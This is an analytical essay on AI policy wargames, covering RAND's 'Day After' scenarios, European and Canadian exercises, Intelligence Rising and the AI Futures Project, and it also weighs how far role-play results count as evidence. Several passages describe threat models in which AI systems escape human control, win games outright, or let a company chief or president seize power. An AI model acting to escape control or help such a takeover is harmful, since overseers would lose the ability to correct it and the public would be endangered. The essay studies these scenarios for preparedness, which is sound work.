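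In a post from about October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player-hours. At two hours per session, that is roughly 700 players, or 13 to 14 per session, counting people again each time they played. RAND's later count of hundreds doesn't include player-hours, and adding up the later reports wouldn't produce a reliable total because they may count some of the same sessions. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* and *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* each cover 26 games, and both include a scenario called Business and Civil Society.

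### Acting before anyone knows who attacked

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack of unknown origin strikes autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. RAND ran the scenario four times in 2025, and in every run players disagreed about what to do because they disagreed about who was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to stop China from moving in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was an AI system outside anyone's control, they needed China's help at once to close off networks, which the United States could hardly ask for while mobilising against China.

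Players did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected. These are the most useful results of the first turn, because a government can prepare them without first working out how to trace attacks.

Current and former government officials filled 17 of the 50 player places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. In one run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. So when Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted a certain plan, this is partly evidence of what researchers think officials need.

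The Cyber Surprise scenario also leaves the attacker's identity uncertain, but it begins with the United States losing an advantage. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter's account of RAND's report on six sessions, explains that American spies have long exploited weaknesses in Chinese computer networks. China then builds an AI system, LING MAO, that repairs those weaknesses. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications, while Taiwan's systems fail as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to China but doesn't prove that it was responsible.

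Many players wanted to escalate. They proposed sabotaging the Chinese system or using the remaining access before it disappeared, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. The players lacked reliable information about what LING MAO could do, or even how far comparable American models had progressed.

The sessions show how a dozen advisers, whose only formal check is a President who isn't in the room, can talk themselves towards something close to war within two hours. This doesn't mean that American officials are generally reckless. The scenario gives them a shrinking advantage, which pushes them to act quickly, and nobody plays a Chinese official who could explain the repairs as ordinary defence.

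### Depending on AI companies

Officials in these games often found that they could order an action but not carry it out. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might control, but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable. The government would need help from the machines' makers and operators, some of them abroad. It might also need experts from AI companies to study the attackers, because it has too few of its own.

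Military operations depend on companies too. In *Red Kraken*, an exercise from the Washington research institute CSIS, an AI agent playing China first disrupted contractors that the American military relies on for logistics. It then attacked the software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, so that the Americans would make decisions based on false information.

The company has even more influence in the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times. According to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players first learn that China's ruling party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims that it has already reached AGI and asks for direct government support. The officials have to judge a technical claim made by a company that wants their help and presumably holds the best evidence.

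Players often favoured more investment and looser energy rules, and they discussed giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted the most aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Others worried more about AI's threat to humanity and were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

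In this scenario, the company invites the government in rather than being seized. In the example game, a president who wants to buy the leading company needs 51 votes on its board, but a chief executive desperate for public money might give him a good deal of influence without any vote. If the government also bypasses its usual procedures, a competitor or a legislator may learn of the arrangement only after it is in place.

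The Viral Uplift scenario raises the question of what the government may demand from companies. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. Players argued about whether to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people trying to misuse them. Restricting models affects every company and scientist who uses them, including those who might help develop a vaccine. Pursuing particular groups avoids this but requires good intelligence about who they are. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be useful under either policy.

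RAND invited a wider range of people to its games about economic and social disruption. Business and civil society leaders from several continents joined former officials in the 26 sessions of the Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society scenarios. Players repeatedly warned that a few AI companies could resist oversight, capture political processes and become as powerful as governments. The wider range of players may explain this concern, but the scenarios also differed, so it is hard to know which mattered more.

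Based on these sessions, RAND recommends that governments test the most advanced AI systems themselves and write playbooks for dealing with dominant companies, with steps ranging from information sharing to emergency intervention. It also recommends that they authorise emergency fiscal measures in advance, to take effect when job losses pass a set level. This would let a legislature debate the measures calmly and attach conditions to them, which it could hardly do during a crisis.

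Companies and civic groups can act without waiting for government approval. *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) uses interviews, earlier research and five RAND exercises to identify what they could do under existing law. For example, insurers, investors and large customers could demand safety measures from AI developers, and unions could plan for job losses. These measures would probably do little in the first week of a crisis.

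### The same method in three European cabinets

In 2026, RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France using the "Day After" method. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played members of a cabinet. These players were serving policymakers, whereas the players in Robot Insurgency had often been analysts.

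Criminals in the scenario use an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the company that makes it. Any minister who acts against the company has to admit that the government backed a dangerous product, and may damage an industry the country wants. The government also can't test the model reliably, so it has to trust the company's account of the risks.

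In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. This model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The ministers can no longer solve the problem by pressuring the company they funded.

Officials in all three countries spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and they wanted to agree on thresholds beforehand. They also saw that a government could use public funding as leverage by requiring information from a company in return. This would have been a useful condition for the support that the American company requested in Two Moonshots. Such a condition works only if ministers are prepared to cut off a company they have praised, and the political damage from doing so was one of their main difficulties in the exercise.

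These three exercises are part of a larger effort. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 more games run between October 2025 and February 2026, either held in Europe or based on European scenarios.

### A day of scenarios in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a day-long workshop for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* explains that participants received a background paper beforehand and discussed five futures for AI by 2030. The workshop was closer to foresight than to a game, since participants compared futures instead of managing one crisis as ministers.

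The organisers built the futures from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. In the mildest future, AI stops improving. In another, people still control most AI systems, but society has become dangerously dependent on them. The other three involve superintelligence. In one, two or more actors control superintelligent systems and may go to war. In another, one actor controls the only such system. In the last, nobody controls the superintelligence.

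The future with a single controlling actor carries the risk of what the organisers call global tyranny, which the "Day After" scenarios mostly leave out. Participants recommended checks and balances at three levels, to stop a chief executive and their allies from taking control of a company's AI, a political or military leader from doing so within a country, and one country from doing so for the world. American players in Two Moonshots could see being first as a form of safety, but Canadian officials have more reason to ask what happens if someone else is first.

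However, the organisers had put tyranny on the agenda, so the participants didn't discover it independently. "Build checks and balances" also doesn't specify a procedure. In a role-play, somebody would have had to decide which official may refuse an order and what happens to her if she does.

### From findings to plans

A list of missing plans is useful only if somebody then writes them. CNA's *From Exercises to Real World Readiness Enhancing Cyber Response* (2025) describes how to develop such plans for cyberattacks. CNA usually holds workshops to develop a response plan, then uses tabletop exercises to test the draft. For one large American city, it followed the exercise with a report and an improvement plan. An improvement plan normally names the person responsible for each correction and sets a deadline.

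RAND's AI exercises are mostly at an earlier stage, and many of the playbooks mentioned in its reports are plans that players wanted someone to write. Smith and colleagues say that players in future runs might criticise draft playbooks, or be given capabilities that earlier players asked for, such as a quick way to trace the attack. If players who can trace the attack quickly still can't agree on a response, faster tracing was less important than it seemed.

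An invented example, based on the European officials' wish for thresholds, can illustrate the remaining steps. A ministry drafts a rule that the cabinet must be called within an hour if AI-enabled attacks close two hospitals in one day. It then runs the FlowGPT scenario with six groups and gives the draft to three of them. If the groups with the draft take their first decision after 15 minutes on average and the others after 50, the rule seems to save time. The designers should also run a version in which the attacks close one hospital and an election office. If officials with the draft wait for a second hospital to close before they act, that would show the rule has made them slower to notice a different kind of crisis.

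There is little evidence so far that these exercises have changed what governments do. Smith and colleagues report no policy, budget or procedure that changed because of Robot Insurgency, and RAND's summaries of the other exercises don't mention one either. The exercises may have had unpublished effects, since officials seldom announce that a game changed their minds and many crisis plans are secret.

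A sponsor could collect better evidence fairly cheaply by copying the current plan and the relevant budget line before the exercise, then checking both for changes a year later. If the ministry had bought backup communications in the meantime, the sponsor would still have to find out whether it had already planned to buy them. Dated drafts of the plan would help, especially if officials had added something that a player first suggested during the game.

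### When the danger comes from the President

The notes from a "Day After" exercise list what the government lacked. Officials in a crisis nearly always lack time and authority, so the exercise will tend to produce recommendations for more executive power. Players managing a cyberattack are unlikely to object that the President already has too much power. The courses of action proposed by the fictional staffs may strengthen this tendency, because players with two hours will mostly choose among the options they are given.

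A president could abuse the powers that players wanted. The first column of the table below comes from RAND's reports, while the abuses and limits are invented.

| What players or RAND recommended | How a president could abuse it | A limit to test in a later exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down selected vehicles, drones and infrastructure | Stop the buses carrying people to a protest | The order lapses after 14 days unless the legislature renews it |
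| Giving AI companies access to classified data | Reward a loyal company and leave its rivals behind | An independent panel chooses the companies |
| Emergency intervention in a dominant AI company | Take over the company and copy its model | Nobody may copy the model until a court has ruled |
| Tracing foreign influence campaigns quickly | Describe domestic opponents as foreign agents | Opposition leaders may examine the evidence |

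The 14-day limit matters because legislatures are slow. In the example game, a new law takes effect six months after somebody proposes it. If the president's shutdown power lasts until the legislature repeals it, he can use it for at least six months after the first objection. With the limit, he loses the power after 14 days unless the legislature votes to extend it. But the power could then lapse during the attack, and the designers should test that case too.

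RAND's Societal Warfare scenario comes closest to the problem in the last row. In it, China exploits American anger about job losses and AI safety, before the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players in seven sessions struggled to tell protest from foreign influence. They also found that Chinese messages worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies. RAND recommends treating public trust as a national security priority, and its suggestions include retraining workers and securing credible safety commitments from companies.

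Those measures are sensible, but from the cabinet room, a person who has lost her job to AI and joins a protest looks like part of a security problem. She may have a good case against the government's policy, but nobody in the room is responsible for making it. In two of the four Robot Insurgency runs, players discussed the public similarly, mainly as people who might panic or help by destroying dangerous machines.

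The format is reasonable because cabinets do manage crises, and a government with no plan may grab more power than one that has agreed on limits beforehand. Players sometimes raised this problem themselves, as when two Robot Insurgency groups discussed what shutdown switches would mean for civil rights. But none of that scenario's five playbooks covers who may authorise a shutdown, how long it may last or who can appeal against it. Anyone turning the playbooks into law would have to add those rules.

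The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, held five exercises on abuse of power by the executive in May and June 2024, according to *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, a forum post that quotes the Center's description. Each scenario began after an authoritarian candidate had won the presidency. The designers based the president's actions on Donald Trump's public statements about his plans for a second term, but made no prediction about the coming election.

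The 175 participants included Democrats, Republicans and people from neither party. Among them were former governors, cabinet members and members of Congress, retired generals and admirals, business executives, union and religious leaders, and grassroots activists. Some played cabinet secretaries, police officers and military officers. Others played members of Congress, judges, state and local officials, journalists and members of civic groups. Sessions averaged about 35 people, so players whose role was to resist an unlawful order could do so.

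This cast is much better for finding out how institutions might respond to a president who abuses his power, but it can't show how likely such a president is. The premise also makes resistance easier in one respect, because everyone knows from the start that the president is authoritarian. In a real crisis, officials first have to recognise the abuse, and an abusive order may look much like a reasonable one they carried out the week before. The Center's description doesn't mention AI, so we may learn little from the exercises about what happens once a president can use AI to replace officials who refuse his orders.

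A designer could combine the two approaches by adding a third turn to Robot Insurgency. Six months later, the attack is over, but the President has kept the shutdown power. He now orders officials to use it on a rival's campaign vehicles. The same advisers have to respond, joined by a judge, a state governor and the head of the company that operates the switches. The note-taker records who refuses first and whether any limit the advisers wrote in the second turn makes a difference. The advisers shouldn't know about the third turn when they write those limits. Otherwise they will prepare for a dishonest president, which few officials would think to do during a cyberattack.

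## What repeated play has shown about who gains power

To show who tends to gain power, a game needs rival teams, and many groups have to play it under roughly the same rules. RAND's exercises can't show who comes out ahead when states and companies compete, because everyone advises the same President. Intelligence Rising is better suited to this. Its facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024 without significant changes to the core rules.

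### How three facilitators pooled their memories

Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected the lessons of those games from the three people who had run them. Shahar Avin had facilitated 20 games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, some of them together. Alexander Saeri, a fourth author who wasn't a facilitator, led the exercise. He gave each facilitator the record forms from their own games, which described the main events and ranked eleven themes, such as espionage, military threats and competition for researchers. Each facilitator then listed answers to three questions, one of them about recurring storylines, strategies and behaviour. Finally, they sorted their answers into clusters together, using virtual sticky notes.

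Writing the lists separately reduced the risk that two facilitators would simply agree with whoever spoke first. But the three had designed the game together and compared experiences for years, so their memories weren't independent. They also had forms for only 17 games, and a nuclear strike is easier to remember four years later than a treaty two governments quietly signed. Most of the findings use words like "often" instead of counts. The paper lists the relevant rule beside most of the patterns, which helps readers consider how much of each one the designers had built in.

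### Governments and their companies

Players usually formed two blocs along national lines. The players for China and its technology company (Tencent or Baidu) tended to spend most of their turns at the same table planning joint moves, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. The American government's players, by contrast, spent the early turns persuading companies to join them, and often had to offer something in return, such as friendlier regulation. In quite a few games, an American company agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources. American companies also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did, and players rarely prioritized audits that might have caught them.

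The players were responsible for much of this, since they could ally with anyone, but the designers had chosen the teams. If a game has two governments and a company or two from each country, a national alliance is the obvious first idea. A game that included a European maker of chip machinery, or a company with laboratories in both countries, would better test whether teams ally by country.

Late in the game, American companies often formed public-private partnerships with the government. The company often kept the final decision on whether to deploy radically transformative AI, while the state kept its armed forces and could use them to protect the company. American players very rarely invoked the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct companies' work for national security. Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute this to the soft power and wealth companies had built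 up by then.

In the study, the state had all the soldiers but still didn't control the most important decision. The rules may partly explain this, because a company that spends several turns raising its scores is harder to coerce, and players could raise those scores faster than a real company could win over the public. But the companies' advantage in AI research is realistic, and a government that can't build a system itself has to bargain with whoever can.

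Nationalisation was easier in the games for China than for the United States, mainly because of how facilitators ruled on it. An American takeover had to pass extra checks, such as a stability roll representing opposition in Congress or a contest of soft power representing the company's lawsuits. If a facilitator required both, and each had a 60 percent chance of success, the takeover would succeed only 36 percent of the time. A Chinese team wouldn't face those checks. The difference is reasonable, since Congress and the courts can obstruct a president. But because facilitators built it into their rulings, the games aren't evidence that China would find nationalisation easier.

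China also acted more predictably than the United States, again partly because of the rules. American elections depended on a die roll that accounted for factors such as unemployment and unrest, and the US government's players were often preoccupied with winning. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the new president often abandoned earlier agreements, though the damage depended on how the players portrayed that president. The authors list no comparable rule for China.

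Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that nationalisation, especially with international agreements, solved coordination problems best and gave players the best chance of winning. They suggest that governments prepare for it early, with ample safeguards, so that leaders could use it at very short notice. The games are a weak basis for that advice because their separate safety rolls favour merged projects and no score measures whether a government that owns the best AI still obeys its courts.

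### Attacks, theft and broken promises

Power often changed hands through theft. In the later turns, one bloc frequently led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so the bloc with better hackers could steal what its rival's researchers had built. A company that had spent the whole session building a lead could lose it to a theft on the last turn. The rules make hacking attractive because every team has a cyber score and can act in secret, but the situation is still realistic, since a model's weights can be copied without sending soldiers abroad.

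In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked when the leader was close to radically transformative AI. This can look sensible to the runner-up. Suppose it values its own victory at 10, a world run by its rival at 2, and a catastrophe at 0. An attack has a 30 percent chance of bringing victory, a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 40 percent chance of changing nothing. Attacking is then worth 3.8 on average (0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 2), while waiting lets the rival win, which is worth 2.

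The leader could promise to leave the runner-up's government and values alone. Suppose the runner-up values a future under that promise at 6, and an attack would cancel the promise.

| What the leader has promised | Value of waiting | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3.8 |
| Autonomy, and the runner-up is certain of it | 6 | 3.8 |
| Autonomy, but the runner-up sees a 40% chance that the leader keeps its word | 3.6 | 3.8 |

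For roughly this reason, the facilitators came to see agreements that protect both sides' autonomy as critical. They also admit that a state with the only transformative AI could break its promise, and that a binding agreement would require unprecedented cooperation on sensitive technology. In the last row of the table, the promise has no effect because the runner-up doubts it.

The game's victory conditions encourage attacks as well. Players may take risks that a government wouldn't, because a team that comes second has lost, while a real country would still have cities to protect. But the facilitators' fear that a state would see its rival's AI as a threat to its existence doesn't depend on the scoring.

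Games often ended without a single leader because several teams developed radically transformative AI on the final turn. This could happen after one team published a basic breakthrough, or after the facilitator announced that someone outside the game had made one. Real companies also copy each other's published work, so several could plausibly develop such AI at about the same time. But if the facilitator announces the breakthrough one turn later, a single company may have a monopoly. The games are therefore weak evidence of how many organisations would end up with the most advanced AI.

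Players rarely agreed to slow AI down or develop it jointly, and when they did, they often broke the agreement in secret. Under an optional rule, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply or cheat, and told it how easy cheating would be given the effort put into verification. Usually at least one team with plenty of researchers cheated.

A little bad faith is enough to produce this result. If each of four parties complies 80 percent of the time, at least one cheats in 59 percent of games. The private question may also have given some players the idea of cheating. Treaty designers can still learn from the pattern that mostly honest parties aren't enough if one defector with a large laboratory can ruin the agreement.

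Meanwhile, the world usually became less stable. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, global stability fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, six to eight years into the story. The main causes were harmful effects of AI that nobody had dealt with and hostile acts between the United States and China. The designers had built in much of the decline, but the players chose how to use their policy actions. Some government teams were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies pursued AI that would automate jobs on a large scale.

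### Pausing early but not at the end

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the option of waiting. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. Yet many players already knew about the dangers of AI, and in almost every game at least one team championed safety, whether from conviction or to gain soft power. Companies often spent a good deal of time telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners at the end.

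In some games, players paused AI development earlier, before anyone had AGI or the equivalent collection of AI services, and used the time to check that existing systems were safe. The facilitators say these pauses often prevented a catastrophe, though they thought such caution might be less realistic. A company that pauses early gives up a lead it might never have gained, and its rivals may agree to stop too. By the end of the game, however, the company has a finished system to hold back, and a rival may deploy its own while the company waits.

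If one of two companies waits, only one system has to be safe instead of two, but the rival gets the transformative AI. The company can make the world safer only by risking defeat. A real chief executive could face the same choice, so the result may well apply to real races.

The timing of the session probably made waiting even less attractive. Near the end of the final turn, a team has no later turn in which more safety research could help, and after four hours players want to see the dice rolled. Designers could check this by keeping the last turn secret and letting a team that waits raise its system's chance of being safe from, say, 80 to 95 percent. If nobody waits even then, fear of the rival or ambition would explain the choice better than the timing. Designers could also run a version in which no rival is close. The existing result is unusually clear for this study because facilitators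 asked the question directly and always got the same answer, but they asked it when the game was about to end.

### Could one company capture the future?

Players frequently objected to a future in which a single company became rich enough to "capture the future", or gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that players may have been realistic about markets, or may have had trouble imagining a future so unlike the present. They mention the East India Company's dominance in the 1700s as a precedent that players may have overlooked. They also list the objection under common misconceptions, which suggests that they lean towards the second explanation.

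The games give some support to the players' scepticism. Rivals often caught up with the leader or stole its work. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan and took over its chip factories, mainly for their computing power. This set Western companies back significantly, and their wealth couldn't protect them. Only soft, hard and cyber power can win the game outright, so a rich company first has to turn its budget into one of these.

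But American companies also kept the final say in partnerships, and their cash reserves could match or exceed what the government could spend on AI research. A company in that position, with an army protecting it and a government that can't overrule it, has already gone a good way towards controlling the future. It is odd that players so often found that outcome implausible, since players in many games accepted the steps leading to it.

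The East India Company's history supports both sides. It had its own army and came to rule much of India, so a company can acquire the powers of a state. However, it relied on a British charter, and Parliament gradually tightened its control until the Crown took over the company's territories in 1858. The company also needed soldiers and clerks who might obey someone else. If AI systems did that work, the state would have fewer people to win over, so the precedent may understate the danger.

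The two explanations are hard to tell apart because an objection is an opinion about the story rather than a move in the game. The paper doesn't report which players objected or what reasons they gave. A facilitator could ask every objector to name the step that would fail. Designers can test a claim such as "Congress would break up the company" in a later game by having someone play Congress, whereas "That would never happen" names no such step and is closer to a failure of imagination.

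The AI Futures Project reports that in some of its sessions, inattentive governments ceded power to the leading company, something like the future that other players rejected. Its exercise begins after an American company has built an AI that codes better than any person, so governments have much less time to respond than in Intelligence Rising. That difference could explain the result even if neither group of players was more imaginative. The project doesn't say how often governments ceded power.

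Neither ending of *AI 2027* has a chief executive ruling the world, but *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), by the same team, calls this an "all-too-plausible possibility". A written scenario can't show whether officials would notice a takeover in time. The Brennan Center's exercises, described in *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, did let people respond to a leader who abused his power, but that leader was a president who had already won an election.

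The example game could test the company route with fairly little effort. In half the sessions, the chief executive of the leading company would secretly aim to take control of the government, using the hidden loyalty that the rules already let him build. The other players would still expect the president to be the threat. If they gave the chief executive more protection in order to stop the president, the designers would learn how a company might gain power with the help of people trying to prevent a takeover.

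### A cautious America and a cautious China

Two runs of the AI Futures Project's exercise ended in opposite ways. In one, the American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the participants expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and people easily kept control. In the other run, China was the worried and competent country, and it considered both the risk of human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. Everyone else behaved roughly as expected, and the AIs won easily.

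A participant who played in both runs attributed the difference to leverage. The United States had more compute and more influence over other countries. Without a deal, it could expect to win the race if it accepted some risk of an AI takeover, so China would take almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China wanted the deal, it had nothing comparable to offer. Even leading in safety and putting all its resources into catching up on compute would have left it in a difficult position.

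Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States values winning the race at 100, losing control of AI at 0, and a deal at 70. If its leaders see a 10 percent risk of losing control, racing is worth 90 and they refuse the deal. If they see a 50 percent risk, racing is worth 50 and they accept. They prefer the deal only when they put the risk above 30 percent, however frightened China is. China can change their decision only by persuading them that the risk is higher, improving the deal, or making racing less attractive. If they see a 10 percent risk, a threat that lowered the value of racing by 25, to 65, would be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more aggressively and pushed for a deal earlier.

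The two runs aren't a controlled comparison, though. Each happened once, and the AI's goals are drawn at random, so the AI may have been more dangerous in the run that China led. To test the explanation about leverage, designers could give the AI the same goals every time and let a cautious China start with the most compute. If China then got its pause, its weak position would explain the earlier failure better than its players' choices would.

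The AI also grows stronger on a timetable. When Adler played the AI, his character became more capable each round at the pace set by *AI 2027*, including at training even more powerful systems. Human players get no comparable improvement, so a pause is especially valuable to them. The timetable, as well as American leadership, may therefore help explain why people won the first run so easily.

Facilitators' rulings also affect the outcome. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* criticizes quick rulings, and the criticism applies to both this exercise and *The Endgame*. An unusual Chinese proposal could fail because a facilitator with only a minute to decide found it implausible.

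The run led by China seems to conflict with results from Intelligence Rising, in which players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one. When China won, teams had often reduced the safety risks as far as possible. The three facilitators, who describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, say they have become more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protects Western countries' autonomy.

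The difference in how much time the games cover probably explains much of the disagreement. Intelligence Rising often covers more than ten years, in which China can absorb its companies, recruit researchers and build up its cyber power. In the AI Futures run, China had about nine months before superintelligence. The players may also matter, since most of those who played China in Intelligence Rising came from the United States and Europe. The caution they gave the Chinese government could reflect their own concern about AI as much as their knowledge of Beijing.

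The two series had more similar results on conflict. The AI Futures Project says its sessions always include cyberattacks, sometimes an invasion of Taiwan, and in a few cases a world war. Intelligence Rising also produced all kinds of attacks, including nuclear strikes in a few games. This similarity is less significant than it looks, because both games put the United States and China in a race and give them the means to attack each other. A fairer test would start the two countries with a working agreement.

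We learn little from either series about people outside governments and AI companies. Sentient Futures's adaptation of the AI Futures exercise gave such people more to do. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played a session in which great-power moves and food shortages repeatedly overrode their efforts. Mass campaigns struggled when governments cracked down on politics and worried about unrest as war threatened. This is consistent with the Intelligence Rising facilitators' impression that groups rarely change the outcome if they neither do AI research nor have authority over it.

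In Warsaw, however, people did play the advocates, so a missing role can't explain why the campaigns failed. The organisers wanted to test the movement's usual methods under fast AI progress and international tension, which are bad conditions for any campaign that needs years to change public opinion. They could run the game again with the same roles, slower AI progress and no threat of war. If the campaigns still failed, the advocates would have better reason to think their methods were the problem.

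## How far game results count as evidence

Suppose the president in the example game seizes the leading company in three sessions out of five. The designers might conclude that a president could seize the company, explain how he would do it, say that such seizures usually succeed, predict that one will happen, or recommend a law to prevent it. Each of these claims needs more evidence than the one before, and five sessions are only really enough for the first.

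### What each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A president could seize the company before a court rules | One session in which every step looks possible to people who know courts and armies |
| He would do it by replacing soldiers with AI | The players' reasons, written down at the time, and further sessions in which he can't replace the soldiers |
| Such seizures usually succeed | Many sessions with different players and facilitators, and evidence that they behave like real officials and institutions |
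| A president will seize the company | A record of correct forecasts from similar games, and an estimate of how likely a president is to try |
| Freezing the replacement of soldiers would prevent it | Sessions with and without the freeze, alike in everything else, and evidence that a real government would obey it |

One session can support a claim that something could happen, but only if the facilitator's rulings were sensible. If the facilitator let a player acting as president automate an army in a week, the session isn't evidence about real armies. A written story could support the same kind of claim, with the same warning about fictional evidence, but a game has the advantage that other people were trying to stop the president.

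To explain why he won, the designers have to rule out other causes. If he still wins when he can't replace any soldiers with AI, the AI wasn't the reason.

A claim about what "usually" happens could refer to game sessions or to real presidents. Researchers use "external validity" to mean how far a game's result holds for the real situation it represents. Playing more sessions doesn't improve external validity. If the rules make soldiers too obedient, playing a thousand sessions will make the result more precise, but the same mistake will still distort it.

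The order in the table isn't strict, because a game can get the frequency of seizures wrong and still be useful for comparing policies. Even if seizures are far too easy in the example game, a freeze may make them harder for the same reason it would in reality.

### Role-play as a forecast

In 1999 the New Zealand government split what remained of its electricity generator into three companies. Executives at a competitor, Contact Energy, acted out how the generators would behave in the new market. The result contradicted their beliefs, so they ignored it. They then tried game theory and found it unhelpful. According to one of Contact's managers, the role-play had predicted what happened, and the company was worse off for ignoring it.

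In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) tells this story and then tests the method on six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a protest by artists seeking government financial support, and an argument over revenue between American football players and team owners. Participants were given a list of decisions and picked the one they expected. Random choices would have been right 27 percent of the time on average.

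Most of the role-players were university students. They read their own role before the description of the conflict, then met in character until they reached a decision or ran out of time. In the nurses' dispute, union and management had to accept a mediator if they couldn't agree within 30 minutes, a rule that represented the effect of a new employment law. Eighteen of the 22 groups reached the same agreement as the real negotiators.

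*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) later compared the methods on eight conflicts, five of them from the earlier research.

| Method | Correct forecasts, six conflicts | Correct forecasts, eight conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 28% | 32% |
| Game theorists | 37% | 31% |
| Role-play | 64% | 62% |

These results are impressive for a method that needs only students, a room and about an hour. In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, a commentary on the first study, the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong argued that the results probably understate the advantage of role-play because the design favoured game theory. One likely bias is that nine of the 21 game theorists skipped at least one conflict, and Green assumes that they answered the ones they felt most able to predict. Armstrong wasn't a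 neutral judge, though, because his own earlier experiments had supplied 119 of the study's 158 role-play forecasts.

The commentary also suggests that game theorists may have been no better than people using unaided judgement. For the five conflicts in which the parties dealt with each other, *Role Play Works* reports that the theorists were right 28 percent of the time and students 27 percent. The theorists' lead in the first study, which the second study did not find, therefore came almost entirely from the sixth conflict, in which a drug company's board decided what to do about one of its products and nobody played the consumers.

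A more serious problem is the small number of conflicts. Many of the 158 role-play forecasts concern the same dispute, so a misleading description of that dispute would affect them all. According to *Assessing Game Theory*, role-play did better than the other methods in five of the six conflicts. If role-play were only as good as another method, it would still come out ahead in at least five of six conflicts about 11 percent of the time by luck. The size of the differences, which that calculation ignores, makes luck less likely, but the second study added only three more conflicts.

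Role-play may also have done well because it used more people per forecast. In the first study, 933 people produced 158 role-play forecasts, or about six people per forecast, while 290 people produced 207 forecasts by unaided judgement. However, Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found that collaboration didn't appear to affect accuracy, which counts against this explanation. A direct test would compare a group of six discussing a conflict without roles with another group of six acting it out.

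The thesis also tested a cheaper method, structured analogies, in which forecasters think of similar past conflicts and base their predictions on how those ended. Their predictions were right 45 percent of the time. A ministry that can't gather enough players could start with this method, although few past conflicts resemble a government seizing an AI company.

Forecasts about advanced AI are harder than Green's in several ways. His participants predicted one decision, made within institutions they roughly understood, and chose from a list that always included the right answer. The example game has four turns. If it had a 62 percent chance of getting each turn right, given that the earlier turns were right, it would get all four right only 15 percent of the time. Nobody can list every possible result in advance. Green's experiments are a good reason to use role-play to forecast whether the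 leading company's board would accept a particular offer next year, but not to believe a game about who will govern in 2035.

### Experiments with nuclear war

To measure a policy's effect, designers have to change one thing and compare the results. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) reports such a comparison using SIGNAL, an online game in which three invented countries compete for resources, infrastructure and territory over five rounds. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons. In 209 games they had only large ones, and in 216 they also had "tailored" weapons, which either cause a smaller explosion or disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. Strategists have argued since the 1950s about whether such weapons deter attacks or tempt leaders to use them.

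The published coefficients imply that somebody used a nuclear weapon in about 73 percent of games, with or without tailored weapons. But even if 73 percent is exactly right for games without tailored weapons, the figure for games with them could be anywhere from about 64 to 81 percent. So the 425 games, which Reddie and Goldblum believe are the largest wargaming dataset ever collected, still can't rule out an effect that a government would care about.

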